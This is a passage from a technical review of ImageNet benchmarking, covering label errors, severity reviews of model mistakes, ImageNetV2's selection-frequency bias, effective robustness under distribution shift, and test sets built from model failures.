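| Human E | 97.3% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 96.5% | 97.0% |

Human E, the most accurate person on the original images, beat FixRes by 18 images in 1,000. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. On objects, even Human A, the least accurate of the five, did better than FixRes. People's mistakes were mostly on animals. Of the ten images that all five people got wrong, nine show dogs and one shows a monkey, whereas 19 of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong show objects. The people were about equally accurate on the original images and ImageNetV2, while the models dropped 5 to 8 points on ImageNetV2.

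This is good evidence that most of the models' errors on objects were avoidable in 2020. It is weaker evidence of how an ordinary person would do, since few people would study a 400-page guide first. The three people who built the answer key had already seen the test images, though they then avoided them for six months. This earlier exposure can't explain the main result, because Human E had never seen the images.

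### A panel checks every error

By 2022 the best models made so few errors that people could check all of them. That year, in *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues checked the errors of ViT-3B, a network with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. It made 676 apparent mistakes on the 20,000 validation images in Shankar and colleagues' answer key.

Of these answers, 221 were new, meaning no earlier model had given them and nobody had checked them. Five reviewers judged each one separately, discussed any image they disagreed on, and then voted. The work could be slow. To decide whether a yellow car was a taxi, the reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for photographs of its taxis. Those taxis were the same model as the car and had the same style of licence plate.

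The panel struck 140 of the 221 new answers from the list of mistakes, because the answer was right or the label was wrong. It then reviewed the remaining 536 mistakes and struck another 158. Shankar and colleagues' reviewers had already marked at least 77 of those 158 answers as wrong, so even careful reviewers who have studied the classes can be overruled. That left 378 mistakes, 44% fewer than at the start, and raised ViT-3B's multi-label accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%.

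The rise is probably overstated, because the panel looked only at images where the model disagreed with the ImageNet label. It could find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that matched a wrong label. Such cases may be common. On at least 2.8% of the images, EVA-02 predicts a label that ReImageNet's annotators rejected, which is more than ViT-3B's entire remaining error rate of about 2%.

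The comparison with people has a similar weakness. On the 1,000 images from the human test, ViT-3B now scored 97.8% and Greedy Soups, another leading model of 2022, scored 98.6%, against 97.4% for the best person. On objects, the person was still ahead of Greedy Soups, by 99.0% to 98.8%, a difference of about one image. But the panel had rechecked only the images that these models got wrong, so it did not review the person's mistakes on other images.

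### Kinds of error and how bad they are

Vasudevan and colleagues gave each of the 378 mistakes a category.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | The model confuses two similar classes | "Sundial" for a wall clock | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary | The object has no ImageNet class, and the model names a similar one | "Hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% |
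| Spurious correlation | The surroundings suggest an object that isn't there | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical | An unusual member of a class looks like something else | "Hamper" for a stove | 7.9% |

The reviewers looked for pairs of classes that the model kept confusing, since more or cleaner training images of those classes might have helped. Most pairs came up only once or twice, so adding or cleaning images for a handful of classes would fix few of the errors.

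They also graded the mistakes by severity. A major mistake is one that a person who understands the class definitions would find obviously wrong, such as labeling pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". A minor mistake is subtler, such as mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees, another dog breed. About 41% of ViT-3B's mistakes were major, compared with 36% of the 249 that remained for Greedy Soups after the same kind of review. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

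### ImageNet-M

The panel turned the worst errors into a small test set called ImageNet-M (M for "major"). It started from ViT-3B's 155 major mistakes and kept the 68 images on which at least three of four models made a major mistake. The four models were ViT-3B, Greedy Soups, CoCa (an image-text model used without training on ImageNet's labels), and a network first trained on Instagram images. The reviewers tried to list every valid class for each image so that future models wouldn't be marked wrong for correct answers.

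A set this small gives a wide margin of error. A version of CoCa trained further on ImageNet got 42 of the 68 images right, or 61.8%. The usual 95% interval for a share *p* measured on *n* images is

*p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which here comes to 61.8% ± 11.6 points, or roughly 50% to 73%. If the results of two models are treated as independent, they'd have to differ by about 11 images before chance became an unlikely explanation. A paired comparison could detect a smaller gap if the models tend to fail on the same images.

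The way the images were picked is a bigger problem for ranking models. ViT-3B scores 0 by construction, while most older models, from AlexNet to the ResNets, get between 10 and 25 images right, although AlexNet is obviously not better at avoiding gross errors. The set consists of images that ViT-3B and models like it got wrong in 2022, so a model with different weaknesses can get some of them right without being better overall. The further-trained CoCa, which wasn't used to select the images, already got most of the set right in the year it came out.

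Vasudevan and colleagues recommend using ImageNet-M mainly as a set of cases to look through. They imagine one model that gets 40 images right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest, and another that gets 55 right but makes 13 major mistakes. The first might be better for some uses, but a person would have to grade the new mistakes to find out.

### Automating the review

A panel can't review the errors of every new model. An easier substitute is to count the steps between the model's answer and the label in WordNet's hierarchy, but this count doesn't always match the panel's judgment. "Goblet" and "vase" are four steps apart, yet the panel considered confusing them a fine-grained error.

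Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, built a program that sorts errors into the panel's categories. It tries the explanations in order, from least to most severe, and stops at the first that fits:

1. The answer means the same as the label or includes it, as "tusker" includes "African elephant" under ImageNet's definition. The program counts it as correct.
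2. The answer names another object that reviewers had found in the image. This also counts as correct.
3. The answer and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes. The team drew up 161 such groups by hand, asking which classes an untrained person could confuse.
4. The image seems to show something similar to the answer that has no ImageNet class. The program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training images and checks whether any of them belongs to the answer's group. If so, CLIP picks the best name from a list of related WordNet terms, and the error fits this category if that name isn't an ImageNet class.
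5. The image is on the panel's list of non-prototypical examples.
6. The answer and a correct label often appear together in other images, like skis and ski masks. The team took 1,019 such pairs from the ReaL labels.

Whatever remains is a "model failure", the category the team treats as severe.

Of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes, the program left 62 unexplained and agreed with the panel's category on 73.1% of the rest. That is only slightly better than the 69% it would have matched by calling all of the rest fine-grained, the most common category. The program recognised 192 of the 242 errors the panel called fine-grained, but only 7 of the 52 the panel attributed to spurious correlations. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the 85 cases where the two gave different explanations and thought the panel was clearly right in only 32, so some of the disagreement comes from the categories not being clearly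 separated.

They then ran the program on 962 models. In more accurate models, a smaller share of the errors were model failures. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast once multi-label accuracy passed roughly 93%. Among models with the same accuracy, those trained on more images tended to have a lower share of failures. These results suggest that ordinary accuracy understates progress, because model failures, the worst errors, decline fastest.

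The panel had found no clear sign that stronger models fix major errors first, but it compared only two models of similar accuracy, too few to show a trend. The two studies also define severe errors differently. The program treats every fine-grained error as minor, yet the panel classed 36 of the 68 major errors in ImageNet-M as fine-grained. Peychev and colleagues show that better models more often choose a class close to the correct one or make an error with a familiar explanation, but this doesn't establish that their answers look less absurd to people.

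### Whether severe errors are the ones to count

The case for counting only severe errors is that most users don't care about the rest. Someone searching a photo collection for dogs loses nothing if the software mixes up two breeds. A general score would average the cost of each answer:

average cost = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*(*p*ᵢ, *i*)

where *p*ᵢ is the model's answer for image *i* and *w* is the harm that answer does. Top-1 accuracy sets *w* to 1 for every mismatch with the original label. Counting only major errors sets it to 1 for obvious mistakes and 0 for everything else, which is probably closer to what the person with the photo collection needs.

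For other users, severity grades can make the score less useful. The black-footed ferret is an endangered species that looks much like a pet ferret, so a panel would probably call confusing the two minor, but the mistake ruins the result for someone counting wild ferrets. The panel's grades measure how obvious a mistake is rather than how much harm it does. If a person checks the output, an obvious mistake may even be safer, because they'll notice it. Severity grades make the score more useful only when the obvious errors are also the harmful ones, and users can't determine from ImageNet whether that is true of their use.

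The grades are also old, and no one seems to have published a comparable severity review for models from 2025 and 2026. The closest work is the March 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, which describes typical failures without grading them. It suggests that the 2022 categories would need revising for multimodal language models, which struggle with different classes than models trained on ImageNet do. Some of their errors occur because they give answers that aren't on the list of allowed classes. For example, Qwen3-VL answered "camera lens", which isn't an ImageNet class, for an image labelled "lens cap". GPT-4o gave an answer outside the list for 5.3% of all images, and for 16.4% of the images that show no ImageNet object. Many of these answers may describe the picture well but are still marked wrong.

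A new review would also take much more work. EVA-02 gives 4,147 answers that don't match ReImageNet's labels, about six times as many as the panel checked for ViT-3B. Multimodal language models could help by flagging doubtful labels, as GPT-4o did for Kisel and colleagues' annotators.

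## Shifted images: new test sets and how to judge a gain on them

New labels and error reviews leave the photographs unchanged. A model could name every object in ImageNet's validation images and still do badly on pictures from another source, so researchers test models under a distribution shift.

A natural shift comes from collecting different real images, and a synthetic shift from altering existing ones by computer, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial snow. Synthetic shifts are easy to make and fairly easy to interpret, because the experimenter chooses exactly what changes and the old label still applies. With a natural shift, the lighting, framing and choice of object can all change at once, as they do when people photograph their own kitchens. This makes natural shifts more realistic tests, but it also makes it harder to tell why a model's accuracy fell.

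### ImageNetV2: collecting the test set again

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to avoid any shift when they built the test set ImageNetV2. They repeated the original collection as closely as they could, searching the photo site Flickr with similar queries and using images uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. At least ten crowd workers then judged each image in the same way as for ImageNet. The team included some original validation images to compare how often workers selected old and new ones.

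They then matched the new images to the old by selection frequency, the share of workers who ticked an image. If 40% of the original goldfish images had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images came from that range. Finally, they removed incorrect images by hand. The finished set had 10,000 images, ten per class.

Every model did worse on them. AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model they tested, PNASNet, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

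new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

To sort out the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Write *L* for a model's error, *S* and *S*′ for the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D*′ for the populations of images they came from:

*L*(*S*) − *L*(*S*′) = [*L*(*S*) − *L*(*D*)] + [*L*(*D*) − *L*(*D*′)] + [*L*(*D*′) − *L*(*S*′)]

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the middle one is a real difference between the two populations, and the last is random sampling error, which should be no more than about one point with 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues favoured the middle bracket as the explanation, because the slope of 1.11 means that better models lost slightly less. They conceded that their data can't rule out overfitting that contributed equally to every model's drop.

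They also made two easier versions of the test set from the same pool of candidates.

| Version | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same distribution as the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

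"ImageNetV2" usually means the first of the test set's three versions. The team checked the images in all three, but the average score differs by 14 points depending on the version, about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks after AlexNet. An ImageNet score therefore depends heavily on how typical a picture had to look before workers approved it.

### Were the new images harder than intended?

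The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched images should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching itself made them harder.

Coins can illustrate their argument. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and another holds fair coins. To find fair coins that match the trick ones, someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads each time, about one in a thousand. The two sets have identical records over those ten flips, but if the person flips the chosen fair coins again, about half the flips will be tails.

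Photographs can fool the experimenter in the same way. Each image has a true selection frequency *s*, the share of all possible workers who would tick it, but ten workers provide only an estimate *ŝ*. Bayes' rule gives the likely true values behind an estimate:

p(*s* | *ŝ*) ∝ p(*s*) · p(*ŝ* | *s*)

p(*s*) describes how common each true frequency is in the pool an image came from. High values are common among ImageNet's images because they had already passed a vote, while low values are common among the Flickr candidates, which had not. If an image from each pool gets eight ticks out of ten, the ImageNet image's true frequency is probably a little above 0.8 and the Flickr image's a little below. Matching on *ŝ* therefore pairs ImageNet's images with new ones that are less recognisable.

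Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case, in which *s* follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β among the Flickr images and α + 1 and β among ImageNet's. With *n* workers per image, the matched set becomes a mixture:

*n*/(*n* + α + β) · p_ImageNet(*s*) + (α + β)/(*n* + α + β) · p_Flickr(*s*)

For α = β = 2 and ten workers per image, 29% of the mixture follows the distribution of the unfiltered Flickr images. Forty workers would reduce that share to 9%, and no finite number of workers would reduce it to zero. These parameters are illustrative, but they show that ten votes per image can leave a substantial bias.

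To check the prediction, they had 40 new workers judge each image. The originals now averaged 85.2% and the new images 80.7%, whereas the new images had previously led by 2 points. Both averages were probably higher than before because the workers were better paid and had to meet stricter entry requirements. Those changes might have affected the comparison, so the team also reanalysed the votes from 2019. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as predicted.

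They then estimated what models would have scored if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the 40-worker votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate of an image's true frequency, so this corrects too little. The jackknife, which estimates bias by recomputing a result with one observation left out at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting a statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By this last estimate, the mismatch in selection frequencies accounts for about 70% of the original drop.

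The exact share depends on the fitted model, though the estimate stayed stable when the team varied the number of parameters. The team also points to biases it could not correct, which may account for some of the remainder. For example, two groups of workers, several years apart, had accepted ImageNet's images, while only the later group had accepted the new ones.

The statistical argument seems right, and predictions based on it came true. It explains why the new images were harder than intended, but the models' failures on them are still real. The people Shankar and colleagues tested did about equally well on both sets. Pictures that fewer crowd workers tick are evidently still recognisable to someone who has learned the classes, yet models lose accuracy on them. The 11.7-point drop therefore overstates what a model loses on a fresh sample of the same kind, but is a fair measure of what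 it loses on slightly less typical photographs.

The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowers the slope for this team's set of models from 1.13 to 1.01 ± 0.09, so better models may not have had smaller drops in accuracy. Still, a slope of 1 means that gains on the old images carried over to the new ones, which widespread overfitting would have prevented.

### Several objects, one label

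*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) attributes models' lower scores on ImageNetV2 to the scoring method. It reports that about 48% of ImageNetV2's images show several ImageNet classes, compared with about 16% of the original images. Top-1 accuracy accepts only one label per image, so it penalises models on these images and gives lower scores on ImageNetV2, which has more of them.

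They tested 315 models, and top-1 accuracy dropped by 6 to 14 points between the two sets. When any correct class counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and for 78 models it was below 1 point. They also devised a stricter measure. It takes as many of the model's top guesses as the image has labels, averages the results over images with the same number of labels, and then averages those group averages. On this measure the drop was 0 to 6 points.

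The difference between 48% and 16% is doubtful because two teams labeled the images under different rules. Beyer and colleagues produced the ReaL labels for the original images, and Anzaku's group labeled the new ones. Such rules can change the count a lot. ReImageNet's annotators found about twice as many multi-label images as ReaL's raters did in the same set. Shankar and colleagues, whose reviewers examined both sets, put the shares at 30.0% for the original images and 34.4% for the new ones. If the new images have more generous labels, models will get credit for more answers on them, and the accuracy drop will shrink for that reason alone.

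Even if the 48% and 16% were right, they wouldn't explain most of the drop. Tsipras and colleagues measured a 10-point loss on images with several classes, so a share of such images 32 points higher should lower the average by about 0.32 × 10, or 3 points. The human comparison by Shankar and colleagues suggests a similar limit. They accepted any correct answer on both sets, and ResNet-50 still fell by 8.5 points, compared with about 12 for models of similar accuracy on single labels.

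The smaller drop on the stricter measure is hard to interpret. That measure gives a few hundred images with many labels as much weight as tens of thousands with one label, so its points aren't comparable with points of top-1 accuracy. When Anzaku and colleagues compared images with the same number of labels, the median model in most cases still scored lower on ImageNetV2 by their stricter measure. These results don't support their conclusion that models on average do as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original images, or better.

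So single-label scoring probably accounts for a few points of the drop at most. Cluttered pictures may also get fewer ticks, so those points may overlap with the ones Engstrom and colleagues attribute to matching, and the two shares can't simply be added.

### ObjectNet: unusual poses and places

ImageNetV2 kept ImageNet's collection method, but Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately changed it for ObjectNet, released in 2019. They asked people to photograph household objects at home and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A chair might lie on its side in a bathroom, so a model gains little from having learned that chairs stand upright near tables.

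ObjectNet has 50,000 images of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, according to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022). The leading models of the time scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The licence forbids training on the images so that they remain usable as a test.

Part of the drop may also come from ObjectNet's photographs tending to contain more objects, not only from the odd poses and places. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) objected that the original study had run models on whole scenes when the label names a single object. Running them on the object alone raised accuracy by around 20% to 30% in his own tests. Compared with the results published in 2019, this recovered only about 10% to 15% of the loss, and he agreed that models still did far worse than on ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which introduced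 the network BiT-L, reports results with and without cropping to the object. Cropping raised accuracy there too, and the improvement from one model to the next followed the same trend either way.

Neither version isolates the effect of pose and place. When shown the whole photograph, a model has to guess which object the label refers to, as it does on many ImageNet images. Cropping removes that guess because a person has already found the object, but it also removes much of the unusual background. Photographing the same objects in both usual and unusual positions would isolate the effect better.

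ObjectNet also retains photographers' habit of putting objects in the middle of the frame. The evidence comes from a study by Taesiri and colleagues, described in *Corner Cases* (2025), that cropped each image at different positions and zoom levels. Models were most accurate on the central crops.

Two other sets change the style of the picture. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the ImageNet classes.

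### Effective and relative robustness

If a new training method raises accuracy on ObjectNet by 5 points, it may have made the model less dependent on seeing objects in their usual poses, or it may just have made the model better on almost any photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) proposed two measures to tell these cases apart.

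Let acc₁(*f*) be the accuracy of model *f* on ordinary ImageNet images and acc₂(*f*) its accuracy on the shifted ones. Where the shifted set covers only some of the classes, acc₁ uses the same classes. Let β(*x*) be the shifted accuracy one would expect of a standard model with ordinary accuracy *x*. Effective robustness is what the model achieves beyond that expectation:

ρ(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − β(acc₁(*f*))

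Relative robustness is the change that an intervention brings in shifted accuracy, where *f*′ is the model with the intervention and *f* the same model without it:

τ(*f*′) = acc₂(*f*′) − acc₂(*f*)

To find β, Taori and colleagues plot the two accuracies of models that trained only on ImageNet and without any special robustness technique. They first transform each accuracy *p* with the logit function, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and then fit a straight line:

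logit β(*x*) = *a* · logit(*x*) + *b*

The transformation gives a better fit and keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, whereas the untransformed ImageNetV2 line above would predict an accuracy below zero for a model that scores 15% on ImageNet. The transformation also gives a step from 95% to 96% more weight than one from 50% to 51%, which is reasonable because the step to 96% removes a fifth of the remaining errors.

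As an invented example, suppose the fitted line has *a* = 1 and *b* = −ln 2, which means that the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A standard model with 75% ordinary accuracy has odds of 3 to 1, so its odds on the shifted images should be 1.5 to 1, or 60% accuracy. The table compares three interventions on this model.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | ρ | τ |
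|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 | – |
| With intervention A | 80.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | +6.7 |
| With intervention B | 70.0% | 58.0% | 53.8% | +4.2 | −2.0 |
| With intervention C | 76.0% | 65.0% | 61.3% | +3.7 | +5.0 |

Intervention A raises accuracy on shifted images the most, but it has no effective robustness, because any standard model with 80% accuracy on ordinary images would score just as well on the shifted ones. B has the highest effective robustness but lowers accuracy on both test sets. Only C both improves accuracy on shifted images and has effective robustness, which Taori and colleagues require of a useful robustness intervention.

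That standard is too strict for someone who just wants a model for unusual photographs. They should choose A, since it gets the most of those photographs right. Researchers use effective robustness to tell whether a technique helps with the shift more than ordinary progress would.

### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 models in 213 test conditions. They list 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains (these groups add up to 194, not 204). The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and frames from two video collections.

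Standard models' accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test set closely predicted their accuracy on shifted images. A line fitted to the two accuracies accounted for nearly all of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

Hardly any intervention moved a model off the line that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from ImageNet accuracy. Across ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the video frames, the only models with consistently positive effective and relative robustness had trained on more data, and their gains were small. On ImageNetV2, effective robustness was 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.1 points for Noisy Student, which used 300 million additional images. It was −0.2 points for another network trained on the same 300 million images.

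Gains this small are barely distinguishable from the variation among standard models. BN-Inception, which the study counts as a standard model, has an effective robustness of 1.0 on ImageNetV2, and ResNet-50 has −0.8. The evidence that extra data helps comes more from the pattern across several models and test sets than from any one figure.

Models trained on between 1/32 and 1/2 of ImageNet's training images were less accurate on both test sets but stayed on the line, so the amount of ImageNet data in this range did not change their effective robustness. If extra data improves effective robustness, the reason is probably that it differs from ImageNet, but the experiment didn't test training sets larger than ImageNet.

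Some interventions did help with particular shifts:

- Training ResNet-50 on images with heavy JPEG compression gave it 5.4 points of effective and 6.3 points of relative robustness on frames from YouTube videos. The same model had −0.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Video frames have compression flaws of their own, which may be why it helped.
- A combination of two methods that train on distorted copies, DeepAugment and AugMix, gave ResNet-50 10.2 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2 it gave −0.1.
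- Adversarial training teaches a model on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it. In a test that counted a model's worst answer over nearly identical video frames, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. But the ResNet-50 versions averaged 8.5 points less shifted accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50, like intervention B above.

These results are evidence against treating robustness as a single quality, because an intervention that prepares a model for one kind of change may not help with another.

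Synthetic tests were poor substitutes for natural ones. Among the non-standard models, effective robustness to computer-made corruptions such as noise and blur correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial changes, the correlation was −0.05. Effective robustness to corruptions correlated more strongly (0.61) with effective robustness on one set of video frames.

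These correlations are low partly because nearly all the models had an effective robustness close to zero on ImageNetV2, so there were hardly any robust models for a synthetic test to identify. But even a higher correlation doesn't guarantee that training on a corruption will help. Robustness to changes in brightness was among the best predictors, with a correlation of up to 0.56, yet the ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2. Synthetic tests remain useful for measuring robustness to the changes they make, such as camera noise or a deliberate attack.

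### When the line can be trusted

Effective robustness is only as good as the line it is measured from. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why a line might appear. Suppose each image has a difficulty *t* and each model a skill *s*, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − *t*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

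Φ((*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to this accuracy leaves (*s* − μ)/√(σ² + 1), which is a linear function of skill. The same holds for any other test set with its own μ and σ, so accuracies on two sets fall on a straight line after the transformation. (The inverse of Φ, called the probit, behaves much like the logit.)

Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. Still, it identifies the assumption to worry about, that the same images are hard for all models. Different images are hard for a model off the line, and this can happen for reasons other than robustness.

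One reason is how the test set was made. ImageNet-A consists of images that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each additional point of ImageNet accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. A single line can't fit both groups, so they fitted a separate line to each.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested the pattern more widely and found strong linear relations for several other shifts, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. The relation was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. Researchers therefore need to check that the relation is linear for each new shift before using it to compute effective robustness.

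The relation can even reverse, so that models with higher accuracy on ordinary test images do worse on shifted ones. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen when the training labels contain errors and the images contain many features unrelated to the class. A model that fits the wrong labels has to memorise them, and it can use the irrelevant features to do so. This may barely reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, but if the shift changes those features, the memorised rules give wrong answers. Larger training sets didn't remove the problem.

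ImageNet has both wrong labels and irrelevant features, but standard models that score higher on it still tend to score higher under the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues tested. The result is better read as a warning about untested shifts than as a description of ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

A more serious problem for current comparisons is that some models learned from other data. A model trained on ImageNet has seen images like those in the validation set, so only ObjectNet is a shift for it, whereas both test sets are shifts for CLIP, which learned from web images. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy is lower than its general ability would suggest, so the line predicts too low an accuracy for it on ObjectNet, and the difference is counted as effective robustness.

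How robust a model looks depends on which test set is the reference. ImageNet models lost accuracy on Shirali and Hardt's caption-based substitute for ImageNet, while CLIP lost hardly any. If web images were the reference, ImageNet models would therefore be expected to score lower on other test sets, and their actual scores there would look more robust.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues proposed a correction in 2023, in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They predict shifted accuracy from a model's accuracy on several ordinary test sets, which together cover the training data of all the models compared. With ImageNet accuracy *x* and accuracy *y* on a web test set, the baseline becomes

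logit β(*x*, *y*) = *a*₁ · logit(*x*) + *a*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*

On this measure, the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models in effective robustness is much smaller. Their accuracy on shifted images is the same as before, but more of it now counts as the result of training on a wider range of pictures.

The correction needs a test set that resembles each model's training data. Outsiders don't know what data multimodal language models such as GPT-5.4 were trained on, so they can't build such a test set. Some recent work avoids the baseline by measuring how a model's accuracy changes with a known property of the image. *Corner Cases* scores each ImageNet class for how central and how large its objects tend to be. Volkov and colleagues similarly compare toys and drawings with other images. Their comparison doesn't require fitting a line to other models' results, though toys and drawings may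 differ from the other images in more than style.

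## Hard images: test sets made from model failures

Researchers can also make a test set harder by collecting images and discarding the ones that existing models recognise. Such test sets are appealing once scores on ordinary images approach the maximum, because models still have room to improve on them.

Test sets made from model failures are meant to contain hard images. A hard image has a correct label and shows something an attentive person can recognise, but models get it wrong. Models also fail on mislabelled images, which may be easy to recognise. For example, one validation image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge, so a model that answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong.

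*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) examined the 0.39% of ImageNet validation images that none of five ImageNet-trained networks recognised, however the picture was cropped. Some were too dark or blurred to identify, and some showed several objects that the labels left out. Others showed an object in a rare form, or an illusion such as a shadow that looks like a staircase. Only the rare forms and illusions test what a hard test set is meant to test.

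### Three screening rules

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A, a test set of 7,500 images, in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They picked 200 ImageNet classes distinct enough that any confusion between them would be a gross error, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, using users' labels and tags. They then ran two versions of ResNet-50, both limited to the 200 classes, on ten crops of each photograph, and kept it only if both networks got every crop wrong and gave the correct class at most 15% confidence. They allowed each particular confusion at most 15 times, and graduate students picked clear images of a single class by hand. For dragonflies, the ResNet-50 test cut 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452, and the students kept 80.

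Taesiri and colleagues suspected that many such images are hard only because the object is small or badly framed. Enlarging ImageNet-A's images and cropping to the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. They therefore built ImageNet-Hard from images that a model misclassifies even with good framing. The candidates came from ImageNet's validation set, computer-corrupted copies of it, and five other test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. They made 324 crops of each image, nine at each of 36 scales, and kept the image if CLIP got all of them wrong. This left 13,925 images. People then removed 295 that were obviously unanswerable and 2,280 with doubtful labels, and the team dropped 370 more from pairs of overlapping classes such as "tub" and "bathtub". The team estimated that 14.7% of the remaining 10,980 images still had label problems.

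*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of pictures generated with Stable Diffusion. The prompts combined 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, as in "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP recognised about 95% of the results, so the researchers kept only pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all got wrong. In one of them, CLIP mistakes a bench in a swimming pool for swimming trunks. Each picture's label is the object named in the prompt, but the generator sometimes draws something else, so students and then 679 crowd workers checked the pictures. The finished set has 4,835 pictures.

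### The argument from persistent failure

These sets are meant to expose models that rely on spurious cues. If a model recognises shovels by the snow around them, an ordinary test set full of snowy shovels will overstate its ability. Screening removes the images on which such shortcuts work. Other networks also do badly on the remaining images, so the failures are not just quirks of the networks used for screening. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the screening, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, while ordinary classifiers get at least 90% on normal images of the same classes. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy on the set at around 90% and conclude that models share weaknesses that people lack.

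Zhang and colleagues tested this transfer of failures more systematically. They screened generated images with one to eight models, kept the images those models failed on, and tested three other models on them. The three models did worse as the number of screening models increased, but using more than four made little further difference.

On ImageNet-D, multimodal language models had to choose between only two names, the correct one and CLIP's most confident wrong answer, so guessing would score 50%. MiniGPT-4's 72% is therefore less impressive than it looks, and LLaVA's 49.7% is no better than chance. Neither figure is comparable with CLIP's, because CLIP had to choose among all the classes.

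A more basic objection is that wrong labels transfer too. A model that correctly recognizes a suspension bridge in the image labelled "pier" will be marked wrong, and so will every better model after it. Unseen models would have low accuracy on both hard images and mislabelled ones, so people have to look at the images to tell them apart.

The problem affects one of Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons. They applied their screen to ImageNet's ordinary images, and the images it kept were even harder for unseen models than ImageNet-D. A CLIP model not used in the screen scored 11.1% on them, against 21.9% on ImageNet-D. They took this as a sign that generated and natural images expose model failures about equally well. But when Guo applied the same four-model rule to the ImageNet validation images, 41.4% of the images it kept had wrong labels. Wrong labels therefore probably account for much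 of the apparent difficulty of the natural images in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

### Counting the wrong labels that survive

Guo's preprint of November 2026 measures how often the images that models fail on have wrong labels, using ReaL and ReImageNet to check the labels of ImageNet's validation images. Guo ran 103 public classifiers. All 66 of the supervised networks used for the main analysis failed on 1,892 images. ReImageNet can be used to determine whether the original label is wrong for 1,833 of these, and it is wrong for 61% of them, compared with 11.1% of the validation set overall. Under the ReaL labels, the share is 69%, compared with 15.7% overall.

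Most of the rest aren't hard images in the intended sense either. Another 26% of the 1,833 images have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a model may have failed by naming one of the other objects. Only 11% show a single correctly labelled object that none of the 66 networks could name.

A short formula explains how the share of wrong labels grows:

θ = π*c*/*f*

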